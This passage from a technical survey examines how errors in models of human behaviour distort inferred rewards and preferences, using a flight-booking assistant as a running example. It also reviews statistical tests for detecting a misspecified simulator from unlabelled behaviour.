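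A wrong β does not change the ranking, because the formula uses β only to multiply value. Suppose one flight is worth 1 more than another, and the model assumes β = 2.2, but the traveller chooses the better flight only 70% of the time. The inferred difference is 0.39, so the better flight still ranks first. The ranking is preserved even if the true β depends on the person's objective.

However, β must be the same in every state. A traveller might compare long flights carefully and short ones carelessly. The better flight is still the most likely choice in both cases, so the inferred best policies are correct. But the model treats carelessness as a weak preference, so the inferred reward function gives short flights too little weight, and the ranking of the other policies can be wrong.

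A wrong β can also harm calibration. The theorems describe the reward function that a method infers from unlimited data, but with only a few bookings, a simulator that overstates people's reliability makes the posterior overconfident. The scale of the reward also matters when an assistant compares the traveller's gain with an outside drawback, such as the annoyance of a question. If the assistant underestimates the gain by 61%, it will ask too rarely.

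### How a small error can become a large one

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask whether a small error in the human model guarantees a small error in the inferred reward. The ordinary distance between reward functions is a poor measure of that second error. Multiplying all rewards by 100 can produce a function that is far from the original, even though it ranks policies the same way. A tiny reward function and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate criticise the error bounds of Hong and colleagues partly for using this distance.

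The proofs use the STARC distance instead. It removes the parts of each reward function that never affect the ranking, scales what is left to length 1 and takes half the distance between the results. Two functions that give the same ranking have a distance of 0, and two opposite functions have a distance of 1.

Under the STARC distance, no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann-rational model, guarantees a small error when the observed policy is slightly off. For example, if one traveller books cheap flights 50.1% of the time and another 49.9%, their behaviour is almost identical but their inferred preferences are opposite. The result is less worrying because the proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent, and they lose little from a wrong recommendation. The STARC distance does not reflect how small that loss is, because it scales every reward function to the same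 size.

The result about discounting is more serious. If the model's discount factor differs even slightly from the person's, no bound below 0.5 on the STARC distance is guaranteed. At a distance of 0.5, the two scaled functions point 60 degrees apart.

Suppose a traveller accepts an upgrade that is worth 1 to them. A second reward function adds 100 at the moment of the upgrade and subtracts 111.1 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.90, these changes cancel, since 0.90 × 111.1 is about 100, so both reward functions predict the same behaviour. If the traveller's discount factor is really 0.91, the changes come to −1.1, which outweighs the upgrade's value of 1, so the second function implies that the traveller should decline. A method that assumes 0.90 can't distinguish the two functions from behaviour.

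Skalse and Abate prove the same result for small errors about the consequences of actions. If the model sets the flight cancellation rate at 10%, a reward of 900 for a cancellation and −100 otherwise averages to zero and does not affect predicted behaviour. If the true rate is 11%, the same reward averages 10.

These theorems show that a badly wrong reward function can fit the data, not that a method will choose it. Skalse and Abate point out that the results about discounting and consequences do not depend on unusual true objectives, because every true objective has a misleading alternative. A prior that favours small rewards can still help. Few people would want an upgrade worth 101 now and −111.1 a step later, and such a prior makes that explanation improbable, but the prior rather than the behaviour then determines which explanation is chosen.

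### When behaviour can refute the model

Behaviour can contradict the Boltzmann-rational model if the researcher gives up some of the freedom in the reward function or the prior.

Restricting the features limits the behaviour a model can explain. If a traveller's objective consists of four weights, those weights must account for every choice. Ten different pairs of flights give ten choice probabilities, and four weights can't produce most combinations of ten numbers. Suppose the flights in each of two pairs differ only in price, by 100 dollars, but one pair is for a short trip and the other for a long one. A traveller who picks the cheaper flight 90% of the time on short trips and 60% on long ones contradicts any model with a single price weight and a fixed β. Skalse and Abate show that their positive results still hold under such restrictions, provided the restricted reward functions can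 reproduce the behaviour. When they can't, the guarantee no longer applies, and an exact posterior concentrates on the weights that fit least badly.

Choices from several environments can reveal that a human model is wrong if the reward function has to stay the same in all of them. For example, the Boltzmann-rational model is sensitive to duplicate options. If a traveller books cheap and comfortable flights equally often, whether the site lists the comfortable flight once or twice, the model can fit the choices from either menu alone but not both with the same values.

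An informative prior can even reveal that people tend to choose the opposite of what they want. If nine in ten travellers want cheap flights and each traveller books what they want with probability 0.9, 82% of bookings should be cheap. If that probability is 0.1, only 18% should be. If only half the travellers want cheap flights, the share is 50% in both cases.

A contradiction shows that some assumption is false, but not which one. The traveller who is less consistent on long trips may care about comfort on those trips or may pay less attention. If 18% of bookings are cheap, choices may be reversed, or most travellers may want comfort after all.

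### Errors with and without a trace

Reversed choices are the clearest case of an error that behaviour can't reveal. Suppose the simulator still assumes that each choice matches the objective with probability 0.9, but for real travellers the probability is 0.1. Half of them want cheap flights and half want comfort. A real traveller who wants comfort then produces the same bookings as a simulated traveller who wants cheap flights, and vice versa. Since both objectives are equally common, the overall distribution of bookings does not change:

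| Split of the five choices | Simulated travellers | Real travellers | Stated confidence | Share of real travellers for whom it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 5,905 | 5,905 | 99.998% | 0.002% |
| 4–1 | 3,285 | 3,285 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 3–2 | 810 | 810 | 90% | 10% |
| All | 10,000 | 10,000 | 99.1% | 0.9% |

The network's probabilities imply that it is right for 99.1% of travellers, but it is right for only 0.9%. It still passes simulation-based calibration and coverage tests, because they use only simulated travellers. Its forecasts of real bookings pass as well. After four cheap flights and one comfortable one, the network gives the next booking an 89.9% probability of being cheap, and 89.9% of travellers with that history book a cheap flight next.

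A whole population is unlikely to choose this way, but a minority is enough to lower accuracy. If employers' rules reverse the choices of one traveller in ten, regardless of what that traveller wants, the distribution of bookings again stays the same and accuracy falls to 89.3%.

Errors in a human model can therefore do harm and leave a trace, leave a trace without doing harm, or do harm without leaving a trace:

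| Error in the human model | Trace in behaviour | Harm to an exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
| A traveller who wants comfort takes the first flight listed, which is cheap 70% of the time | A share of cheap bookings that no objective reproduces | It concentrates on the wrong objective |
| Real travellers book mostly in the evening, simulated ones at any hour | A different distribution of booking times | None, if the hour does not depend on the objective |
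| Real choices are the reverse of simulated ones | None, if both objectives are equally common | It is right for 0.9% of travellers instead of 99.1% |

The evening bookings are harmless because the probability of each hour is the same for every objective and cancels in Bayes' rule. A network that takes the hour as an input could still give poor estimates for records unlike those in its training data.

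Statistical tests for a simulation gap can detect both the evening bookings and the habit of taking the first flight, but the size of the gap does not show which of them does harm. To detect the reversed choices, researchers need evidence from outside the bookings about what the travellers want.

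## Detecting a wrong simulator from unlabelled behaviour

When an error in a human model changes the simulated behaviour, researchers can detect it by comparing records of real people's behaviour with records from the simulator, without knowing what the real people wanted. The available tests differ in how many people they need and in how much researchers can learn about the cause from a positive result.

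### How many travellers reveal the error

Take again the travellers who follow their objective in 70% of choices instead of the assumed 90%. After five choices each, the splits are:

| Split of the five choices | Simulated travellers | Real travellers |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 59% | 17% |
| 4–1 | 33% | 39% |
| 3–2 | 8% | 44% |

A single traveller with a three-to-two split does not reveal the error. The simulator also produces such a split for 8.1% of travellers, so a test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% cannot flag it. The split is 5.4 times as likely at the lower reliability, but a researcher who initially gave that reliability a 5% probability would raise that probability only to 22%.

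With more travellers, a simple test is to count the three-to-two splits and raise an alarm if there are too many. Its power is the probability that it detects the error:

| Travellers | Alarm at | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 2 or more splits of 3–2 | 3.5% | 59% |
| 10 | 3 or more | 4.1% | 89% |
| 20 | 5 or more | 1.9% | 98% |

A long record from one traveller can also reveal a wrong simulator. With 20 choices, the researcher can raise an alarm if the traveller books each kind of flight at least five times. The false-alarm rate is then 4.3% and the power is 76%. With 40 choices and a threshold of eight, the power is 94%. An alarm from one long record shows only that the simulator is wrong for that traveller, who may be unusually careless.

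These figures are optimistic because the test counts exactly the feature that the error changes. Researchers usually don't know in advance how their simulator is wrong, so they need tests that cover many features at once.

### Measuring the gap between summaries

The most direct test of this kind for amortized networks comes from Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*. It uses h(x), the summary network's output for a person's behaviour x. Training minimises

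L = average of −log q(θ | h(x)) + γ · MMD²(h(x), N(0, I))

The first term is the usual loss of neural posterior estimation. The second pushes the summaries of simulated people towards a standard Gaussian distribution, and γ sets its weight. This gives the summaries a known shape, so people who behave unlike the simulated ones tend to stand out. In the paper's experiments, the second term did not make the posteriors worse.

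MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that researchers can estimate from samples. For real summaries r and simulated summaries s, it is

MMD² = average of k(r, r′) + average of k(s, s′) − 2 · average of k(r, s)

The kernel k measures how similar two summaries are. Schmitt and colleagues use a sum of Gaussian curves, which is high for nearby summaries and close to zero for distant ones. If the summaries of real and simulated people have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

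The flight example can use a simpler kernel, where k is 1 if two travellers have the same split and 0 otherwise. The probability of having the same split is 0.374 for two real travellers, 0.463 for two simulated travellers, and 0.264 for one of each. The squared MMD is therefore about 0.31.

Chance alone makes the estimate larger than zero in any finite sample, so the test needs a threshold:

1. Simulate a large reference group and compute its summaries.
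2. Simulate a fresh group of N people, where N is the number of real people, and compute its MMD from the reference group.
3. Repeat the second step many times. The results form the null distribution, which shows how large the MMD gets when the simulator is right.
4. Compute the MMD for the N real people and raise an alarm if it exceeds 95% of the null distribution.

This version can also be run on a single person. With the simple kernel, one traveller has a squared MMD of 0.28 after a five-to-nil split, 0.81 after four to one and 1.30 after three to two. The largest value occurs for 8.1% of simulated travellers, which is too often for the test to raise an alarm for one traveller, as in the earlier calculation.

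This test uses a definition of misspecification that compares whole populations, so a simulator can fail even if it describes every individual correctly. If 80% of real travellers want cheap flights and the prior says 50%, then 74% of real bookings are cheap, but only half of simulated bookings are. For the same reason, a test of one person can raise an alarm because that person has a rare but genuine preference.

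### Which summaries to keep

In their first experiment, Schmitt and colleagues trained a network to infer the two means of a two-dimensional Gaussian from 100 observations. They then introduced three types of error: a wrong prior for the means, a wrong variance in the simulator, and noise from a different distribution. A summary network with two outputs, the minimum for this task, revealed the wrong priors but neither of the other errors. A summary network with four outputs revealed all three.

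The posterior depends on the data only through two sample means. In the simulations, each mean has a variance of 1 from the prior plus 0.01 from the noise, so doubling the noise variance raises the total from 1.01 to 1.02, which is almost impossible to detect. The sample variance, by contrast, doubles from about 1 to about 2, a change of seven standard deviations. But training does not push a network with two outputs to retain the sample variance, because that statistic doesn't help to infer the means.

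The larger network was more sensitive, but when the noise or the variance was wrong, its posterior means were less accurate than those of the two-output network, which stayed fairly accurate. Schmitt and colleagues suggest a larger summary when detection matters most and a smaller one when robustness does. But an accurate mean does not guarantee correct confidence. When the true noise variance is double the assumed value, the correct posterior has a standard deviation of 0.14, but the assumed model gives 0.10.

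The number of cheap bookings is the only summary needed to compute the posterior for the simulated travellers, and it would reveal the lower reliability and the wrong prior. But suppose that real travellers with four cheap bookings and one comfortable one always booked the comfortable flight last. They may have changed their minds, in which case a confident inference that they prefer cheap flights is out of date. The simulator puts the comfortable booking last only a fifth of the time, but the number of cheap bookings is the same wherever that booking falls. The summary also has to include the order of the bookings to reveal this error, and each flight's position in the list to reveal a habit of taking the first flight listed.

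Published psychology studies are one source of such features. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) evaluates language models that play the participants in 12 human studies, covering cognitive biases, strategic interaction and social psychology. It recomputes each study's statistics from the simulated answers and compares them with the published human results on 45 hypotheses. The same approach could show whether a human simulator reproduces known biases, even if the original records are unavailable.

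### Power with one person and with several

Most of the evidence on the test's power comes from scientific simulators. In a model of tumour growth, Schmitt and colleagues removed cells to imitate dead tissue, which the simulator did not include. When the rate of cell death was 75%, the test detected this error essentially every time.

A model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany gave more varied results. Schmitt and colleagues generated data from three versions that each lacked one part of the full model, and measured the test's power at a false-alarm rate of 5%:

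| Part missing from the data-generating model | One time series | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health interventions | 99.8% | 95.8% | About 100% |
| The process of observing cases | 78.9% | 80.4% | About 100% |
| Carriers of the virus | 63.1% | 69.0% | About 100% |

One time series corresponds to one person's record, so records from a handful of people may be enough to detect some errors. But the real German data consisted of a single series, which passed the test, and Schmitt and colleagues concluded that the model was well specified for that period. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because with one series the test would miss the error about carriers 37% of the time.

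The experiment closest to human objectives used a drift-diffusion model, a two-choice model of the same evidence-accumulation type as CogFormer's simulators. It had five parameters, and the network compressed each person's response times into ten summaries. The researchers replaced 10% of the simulated responses with fast guesses, such as a distracted person might make, with very slow responses, or with a mixture of the two. They then compared the network's posterior with that of a reliable sampler:

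| Contamination | Gap between summaries (MMD) | Distance from the sampler's posterior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Slow responses | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| Fast and slow responses | 2.33 | 1.90 |
| Fast guesses | 2.68 | 2.66 |

The network did worse as the gap grew. The sampler used the same decision model, with no allowance for guesses or slow responses, so the distances measure how badly the network approximates the posterior of a wrong model. They don't measure how far that posterior is from the person's true parameters. All the people were simulated, and none of the parameters described what they wanted.

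### Finding the summary that doesn't fit

An MMD alarm does not say which aspect of behaviour is wrong. Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*, compute a separate probability of misspecification for each summary. They assume that the simulator would have produced summaries x, but that the researcher observes y, which may contain errors. For each summary j, a hidden switch z decides how large the error can be:

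- If z = 0, the summary fits the simulator, and y follows a normal distribution around x with a standard deviation of 0.01.
- If z = 1, the summary does not fit, and y follows a Cauchy distribution around x with a scale of 0.25, which allows very large errors.

The method first rescales each summary to have a standard deviation of 1 in the simulations. The prior gives each switch a 50% chance of being on. A neural network learns the joint distribution of the simulated summaries, and a sampler then draws combinations of x and z that could explain the observed y. The share of samples in which a switch is on is the posterior probability that its summary is misspecified. A probability above the prior's 50% is evidence of misspecification, and a lower one is evidence against it.

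A single summary can provide much stronger evidence for misspecification than against it. For example, if the summary follows a standard normal distribution in the simulations, an observed value four standard deviations from the centre gives a misspecification probability of 98%, but a value exactly at the centre lowers the probability only to 45%.

Ward and colleagues tested the method on four simulators with known errors. In a Gaussian example where the real variance was twice the assumed one, the probability of misspecification was 94% for the sample variance and 43% for the sample mean. In an epidemic model, they cut weekend case counts by 5% and added the missing cases on Monday. Of six summaries, only the correlation between successive days stood out, which would lead a researcher to look at day-to-day changes and find the reporting delay. In a tumour model, the method correctly identified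 the number of cancer cells as the misspecified summary. The method works best when a few summaries are wrong and the rest fit. When they added a little noise to all ten summaries of the fourth model, the probabilities gave almost no evidence either way.

For a traveller, useful summaries might be the share of cheap bookings, the number of switches between cheap and comfortable flights, and the share of bookings for the first flight listed. A high probability for the last would point to a habit rather than a preference. Ward and colleagues prefer hand-picked summaries because learned ones often have no clear meaning.

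Sometimes the data show that one of two summaries is wrong but not which one. For example, the traveller picks the cheaper flight less consistently on long trips than on short ones. One price weight explains the short trips and another explains the long ones, so either summary could be misspecified. This ambiguity shows up in the sampler's output, where each switch is often off alone but the two are rarely off together.

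### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check tests whether the inferred objective can reproduce the person's behaviour. The researcher draws objectives from the posterior, simulates new behaviour from each, and compares some feature of it with the person's actual behaviour. Kelly and colleagues describe such checks as part of a cycle in which researchers revise a poorly fitting model's prior, assumptions or structure.

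For the traveller with 70 cheap bookings out of 100, nearly all objectives drawn from the exact posterior are "cheap". Records simulated from these objectives average about 90 cheap bookings, with a standard deviation of 3. The real record is nearly seven standard deviations below that average, so the simulator fails the check.

Smaller discrepancies are easy to miss because the check uses the same data twice. The posterior has already moved towards the person's behaviour, so that behaviour looks less surprising than it should. In the earlier example of a weight with a normal prior and a single measurement with equally large noise, a measurement at the edge of the top 5% of simulated people gets a p-value of 17%. The p-value falls below 5% only when the measurement is so high that no more than 0.2% of simulated people exceed it. The false-alarm rate is therefore 0.2% instead of the nominal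 5%, and the check has less power.

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists three remedies: recalibrating the p-value with simulations, removing the tested feature from the data that inform the posterior, and checking the predictions on held-out data. The last is the simplest to apply to human choices, because researchers can infer an objective from a traveller's earlier bookings and check it on later ones.

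Ward and colleagues also point out that a check may fail because the simulator is wrong or because the network computed the wrong posterior. When the likelihood is available, importance sampling or a sampler can rule out a network error. Schmitt and colleagues raise the opposite problem, that a posterior from a wrong model can look legitimate, so they test the summaries before using the posterior.

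Liu and colleagues propose another test, which compares two ways of fitting a distribution Q over objectives. Bayes' rule is equivalent to minimising

−Σ average of log p(xᵢ | θ) + KL(Q ‖ prior)

where the sum runs over the choices xᵢ and the average over objectives drawn from Q. The alternative, a "predictively oriented" posterior, takes the average before the logarithm:

−Σ log (average of p(xᵢ | θ)) + KL(Q ‖ prior)

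This rewards Q for predicting each choice well as a mixture of objectives. For the traveller who books cheap flights 70% of the time, Bayes' rule eventually predicts 90%. The alternative settles on 75% "cheap" and 25% "comfort", which predicts exactly 70%. This disagreement is a sign of misspecification. The 75% is a mixing weight that fits the forecasts to the bookings, not the probability that the traveller wants cheap flights.

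To set the threshold, Liu and colleagues simulate new data from the fitted model and recompute both posteriors each time, which is practical only if simulation and inference are fast. They prove for some linear regression models that the false-alarm rate approaches its nominal level in large samples. Their experiments cover regression and mapping underground rock from seismic waves, not behaviour. The test would also miss some errors in the flight example. If a traveller follows their objective in 97% of choices, no mixture of the two objectives predicts more than 90%, so both methods predict 90% and agree.

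### Testing for many suspected errors

If a researcher can say how people might differ from the simulator, it is possible to test for each difference directly. Anau Montel, Alvey and Weniger (2024), in *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference*, add a distortion i to the simulator's output and train a network to estimate

tᵢ(x) = −2 log [p(x | simulator) / p(x | simulator with distortion i)]

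A high value means the distorted simulator explains the data better. In the flight example, if the distortion lowers reliability from 0.9 to 0.7, a three-to-two split scores 3.4, a four-to-one split 0.3 and a five-to-nil split −2.5. The researcher adds up the scores of all travellers. Other distortions could make some travellers take the first flight in the list, repeat their last booking or ignore small differences in price.

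Each of these is a localized test, which looks for one specific error. An aggregated test sums tᵢ over many distortions, which helps when behaviour departs from the simulator in many ways that are each too small to notice alone.

Running many tests creates false alarms. The main example by Anau Montel and colleagues is a noisy wave measured at 100 points, with distortions of three widths. It involves 300 localized and three aggregated tests. At a threshold of 5% each, about 15 of the 303 would raise an alarm on data from a perfect simulator. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, but this is too strict when tests overlap, as tests for distortions at neighbouring points do. Anau Montel and colleagues correct for the overlap with simulations:

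1. Simulate many data sets from the undistorted simulator and run all 303 tests on each.
2. Record the smallest of the 303 p-values for each simulated data set.
3. Find the smallest p-value for the real data.
4. Report the share of simulated data sets whose smallest p-value is at least as low. This share is the global p-value.

A global p-value of 5% would require a smallest p-value of 5% if all 303 tests were copies of one another, and about 0.017% if they were independent. The simulations give the right value between these extremes without a formula for how the tests overlap.

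In the example, the tests identified the correct width of the distortion, and the localized tests also found its position. Anau Montel and colleagues then applied the method to real data from the first detected gravitational wave and found no sign of an error, with global p-values of a few tenths. They have not applied it to human choices. The main difficulty there would be listing the distortions, since a bias that nobody thought to include may go undetected.

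### A threshold within one person's record

Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, use a detection test to decide when a posterior needs correcting. Their test asks whether one data set agrees with its own summary. A network learns from simulations what the individual observations should look like on average, given the summary. The test statistic is the squared distance

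‖μ(s) − average of φ(xₙ)‖²

where s is the summary, φ(xₙ) is a list of numerical features of observation n, and μ(s) is the network's prediction for their average. Khoo and colleagues set aside 5% of the training simulations, compute the distance for each, and place the threshold so that 5% of these would cause a false alarm.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced a fifth of the 100 observations in each data set with outliers. The test missed many of the smaller shifts, so they did not trigger the correction, and the resulting posterior was less accurate at some small shifts than at larger ones. A test can thus have the intended false-alarm rate and still miss errors large enough to distort the posterior.

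For human choices, the result depends on how much detail each record contains. If every observation is either "cheap" or "comfort" and the summary is the share of cheap bookings, the summary determines the average observation. An accurate network then gives a distance of zero for every traveller, however unreliable their choices are. The test needs details that the summary does not capture, such as the price and list position of each booked flight. It also needs many choices from each person. Khoo and colleagues used 100 observations per data set in their main experiments.

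### Why an alarm doesn't show that the objective is wrong

All of these tests compare observed behaviour with simulated behaviour, and a mismatch can have several causes with very different consequences. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) distinguishes a simulator that can't represent the real process, a prior that gives the relevant parameters too little probability, and data unlike anything in the training simulations. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) adds that a mismatch can occur even when the model is right, if there are too few simulations to cover what it can produce. More simulations would fix that last problem, but they wouldn't correct a wrong model of how people choose.

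A larger MMD can accompany a smaller error. In another experiment by Schmitt and colleagues, a network inferred 20 numbers that describe handwriting style from an image of a digit and the digit's label. It had trained only on the digits 0 to 4 in ordinary styles. Extreme styles of these digits gave an MMD of 0.165 and an average error of 0.90. The digit 9, which was not in the training data, gave an MMD of 2.47, 15 times as large, but a smaller average error of 0.69.

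In the flight example, the same alarm can occur whether the inferred objective is usually right or unrelated to the traveller's own. When real travellers follow their objective in 70% of choices, the network's preferred objective is right for 84% of them, while its average confidence is 96%. The network picks the same objective as it would with a correct simulator, but is overconfident. If travellers instead follow their employer's preference in 70% of choices, and that preference is unrelated to their own, the splits are exactly the same. Every test based on the splits therefore gives the same result, but the network is right about the traveller's own objective only half the time.

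Data from more travellers would make the alarm more certain in both cases but would not help distinguish them. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) makes the general point that the size of the gap does not determine whether a meaningful correction to the posterior is possible, because the gap contains no extra information about θ. The absence of an alarm does not show that the simulator is right either, since some errors do not affect behaviour.

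## Experiments in which the simulated human is wrong on purpose

Researchers can measure how much harm an error in a human model does by introducing the error themselves. They generate behaviour with one human model, infer the objective with another, and compare the inferred objective with the one used to generate the behaviour. Because they know both the error and the true objective, they can also measure the harm from errors that can't be detected from behaviour. The random rounds in the flight-recommendation study were a small experiment of this kind.

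### Cross-simulator coverage

A systematic version has four steps:

1. Write several human simulators that share the same objectives but differ in how people act on them.
2. Train one network on each simulator.
3. Simulate new people from every simulator and give their behaviour to every network.
4. For each pairing, compare the network's confidence with how often it is right, or the coverage of its credible regions with their stated level.

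The results form a table with a row for each training simulator and a column for each test simulator. The diagonal contains the ordinary calibration checks, and the other cells show calibration when the human model is wrong.

Take three simulators of travellers who make five bookings each. In two of them, travellers follow their objective in 90% or 70% of choices. In the third, the figure is 90%, but employers' rules reverse the choices of one traveller in ten. Each cell gives the average confidence, then the share of travellers for whom the network's preferred objective is right:

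| Trained on | Tested on 90% | Tested on 70% | Tested on employers' rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% / 99.1% | 95.5% / 83.7% | 99.1% / 89.3% |
| 70% | 94.3% / 99.1% | 83.7% / 83.7% | 94.3% / 89.3% |
| Employers' rules | 89.3% / 99.1% | 86.4% / 83.7% | 89.3% / 89.3% |

The middle cell of the top row is calculated from the splits that the 70% simulator produces, which are five to nil for 17.05% of travellers, four to one for 38.85% and three to two for 44.1%. The network trained at 90% gives the majority objective a probability of 99.998%, 99.9% and 90% in these groups, for a weighted average of 95.5%. That objective is correct for 98.6%, 92.7% and 70% of them, for a weighted average of 83.7%. The network's 90% credible region always contains only the majority objective, so its coverage is also 83.7%.

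All three networks give the majority objective the higher probability, so within a column the hit rate is the same and only the confidence changes. At 70%, the bottom row looks well calibrated, with an average confidence of 86.4% and a hit rate of 83.7%, but only because two errors partly cancel. The network is overconfident after a three-to-two split, where it returns 82% and is right for 70% of travellers, and underconfident after a five-to-nil split, where it returns 90% and is right for 98.6%. Each cell therefore needs its own reliability curve.

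Astrophysicists have run such tests on their own simulators. *Simulation-based inference from the Lyman-alpha forest 1D power spectrum with CAMELS* (2026) trained a network on one model of galaxy formation, IllustrisTNG, and tested it on another, SIMBA. Both the coverage curves and TARP showed that the network was overconfident, even after the researchers corrected for a known difference in brightness between the two models.

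### When a small modelling error stays small

The main experiments on reward inference date from 2020 to 2022. Most of them calculate the inferred reward directly, without an amortized network, so the errors come from the human model.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, start with a worst case. A person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ), so people with a low θ prefer low numbers. If someone picks 1, a Boltzmann-rational model infers a θ close to 1. But suppose people with θ below 0.001 have a quirk that makes them a billion times as likely as the model assumes to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. Then a θ close to 0 best explains the choice. The interval can be so narrow that the quirk barely changes the overall distribution of choices.

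Hong and colleagues prove that such a person exists for any problem with continuous actions, any record of behaviour and any limit on the model's error, however small. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to affect exactly the choices that the researcher happened to observe.

Their positive result bounds the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̃, the objective that makes the recorded behaviour most probable:

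average of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · average of KL(real choices ‖ assumed choices)

The divergence measures the difference between how a person with the true objective θ\* actually chooses and how the model predicts they choose, averaged over the states the person visits. The proof assumes that behaviour identifies a single objective and that the log-probability of every choice is strongly concave in θ, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, an action that loses its appeal as θ rises must never regain it. This condition can fail even in simple problems. In a three-by-three grid that Hong and colleagues describe, moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

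With unlimited data, the estimate θ̃ is the objective at which the model's choices diverge least from the real ones. Moving from θ̃ to θ\* raises the divergence by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them, so the divergence at θ\* is at least that large. Rearranging gives the bound.

For example, the traveller from earlier picks a flight worth 1 more only 70% of the time, when the model assumes 90%. The divergence is 0.154 and the curvature is at least 0.43, so the squared error is at most 0.71. The inferred difference is 0.39 rather than 1, so the actual squared error is 0.38.

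The guarantee can be too loose to use for particular biases. When the model has the wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues limit the divergence to

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound allows a divergence of 500. It doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's later theorem on discounting, because that theorem concerns unrestricted reward functions, for which behaviour doesn't identify a single objective.

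In the experiments, the errors were much smaller than these worst cases. In the grid tasks, simulated people crossed grids containing lava, a distant goal, and a smaller, nearer reward. Some underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. In the spacecraft-landing task, where θ was the position of the landing pad, some simulated pilots misjudged their engines and others had not finished learning to fly. In every case, the error in the inferred reward grew at most linearly with the divergence.

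Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A network trained to imitate the pooled recordings served as the "real" human. As the researchers blended more of this network into the assumed model, which began as a near-optimal pilot, the estimate of the pad's position improved. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the blend moves straight towards the network that generates the behaviour, while an improved model of people might correct one bias and introduce another. Pooling also hides differences between the ten players.

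### The cost of assuming Boltzmann rationality

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight departures from perfect rationality by altering the equation that a rational planner solves. Besides Boltzmann noise, they included:

- an illusion of control, in which people treat likely outcomes as nearly certain
- optimism or pessimism about chance events
- loss aversion
- attention only to the most intense moment of an experience
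- three forms of short-sightedness: a low discount factor, a short planning horizon and hyperbolic discounting, which discounts the near future most steeply.

Their main test used 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible objectives. They computed the exact posterior from up to 30 steps of behaviour and scored it by log loss, the negative log of the probability given to the true objective. Lower is better, and a uniform prior would score log 64, or about 4.16.

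When the inference assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10 regardless of the real bias, the log loss rose sharply and could exceed that of the prior, in which case the system would have done better to ignore the behaviour. Whether the model accounted for the bias mattered much more than the type of bias.

For example, in a grid with two rewards, a short-sighted person who plans at most four steps ahead sees only the nearer one and walks to it. A Boltzmann-rational person would take that path only if the nearer reward were not much smaller than the farther one. The model therefore infers that the person values the two about equally or prefers the nearer, even though the path contains no information about the farther reward.

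In many cases, inference with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still beat the Boltzmann assumption. Confusing a short planning horizon with a low discount factor also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

A correctly modelled bias can make a human's objective easier to infer. In a simulated motorway merge with four possible objectives, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically whatever their objective, and the log loss was 1.383, about the same as guessing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the log loss fell to 0.690.

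Log loss combines accuracy and calibration, so a score worse than the prior's doesn't mean that the inferred objective is usually wrong. Suppose real travellers follow their objective in 60% of choices, but the network is based on a rate of 90%. After five bookings, the objective it rates most probable is correct for 68% of travellers, but its log loss is 1.19, worse than the 0.69 of a network that always returns 50%, because log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

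### Wrong assumptions about the options

A human model can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who notices only an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper pack infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

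Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated paths across four grids with lava, always choosing the best path from a limited set. They gave the robot a different set and compared its posterior with the one it would have reached with the correct set. Regret is the reward lost because of the difference, and a negative value means that the error helped:

| The robot's assumed options | Best option | Usual effect on confidence | Mean regret |
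|---|---|---|---|
| Some real options missing | Available to both | Too high | 0.04 |
| Extra options added | Available to both | Too low | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some added | Available to both | Too high | −0.001 |
| Extra options added | Only in the robot's set | Too low | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some added | Only in the robot's set | Either | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change the robot's behaviour. The bottom row had a few cases of very high regret, up to 24.7. These occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. The robot then infers that the person wants the opposite of what they want.

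The same reversal can happen with flights. A traveller who wants to save money sees flights at 400 and 450 dollars and books the cheaper one. An assistant starts with equal probabilities for "wants cheap flights" and "wants expensive flights", and assumes that each 100 dollars changes a flight's value by 1, with β = 1. If the assistant considers only the two flights the traveller saw, the probability of "wants cheap flights" rises to 62%. If it wrongly adds flights at 200 and 300 dollars, the probability is 21% instead. If it also leaves out the 450-dollar flight, the traveller appears to have picked the most expensive option, and the probability is 12%.

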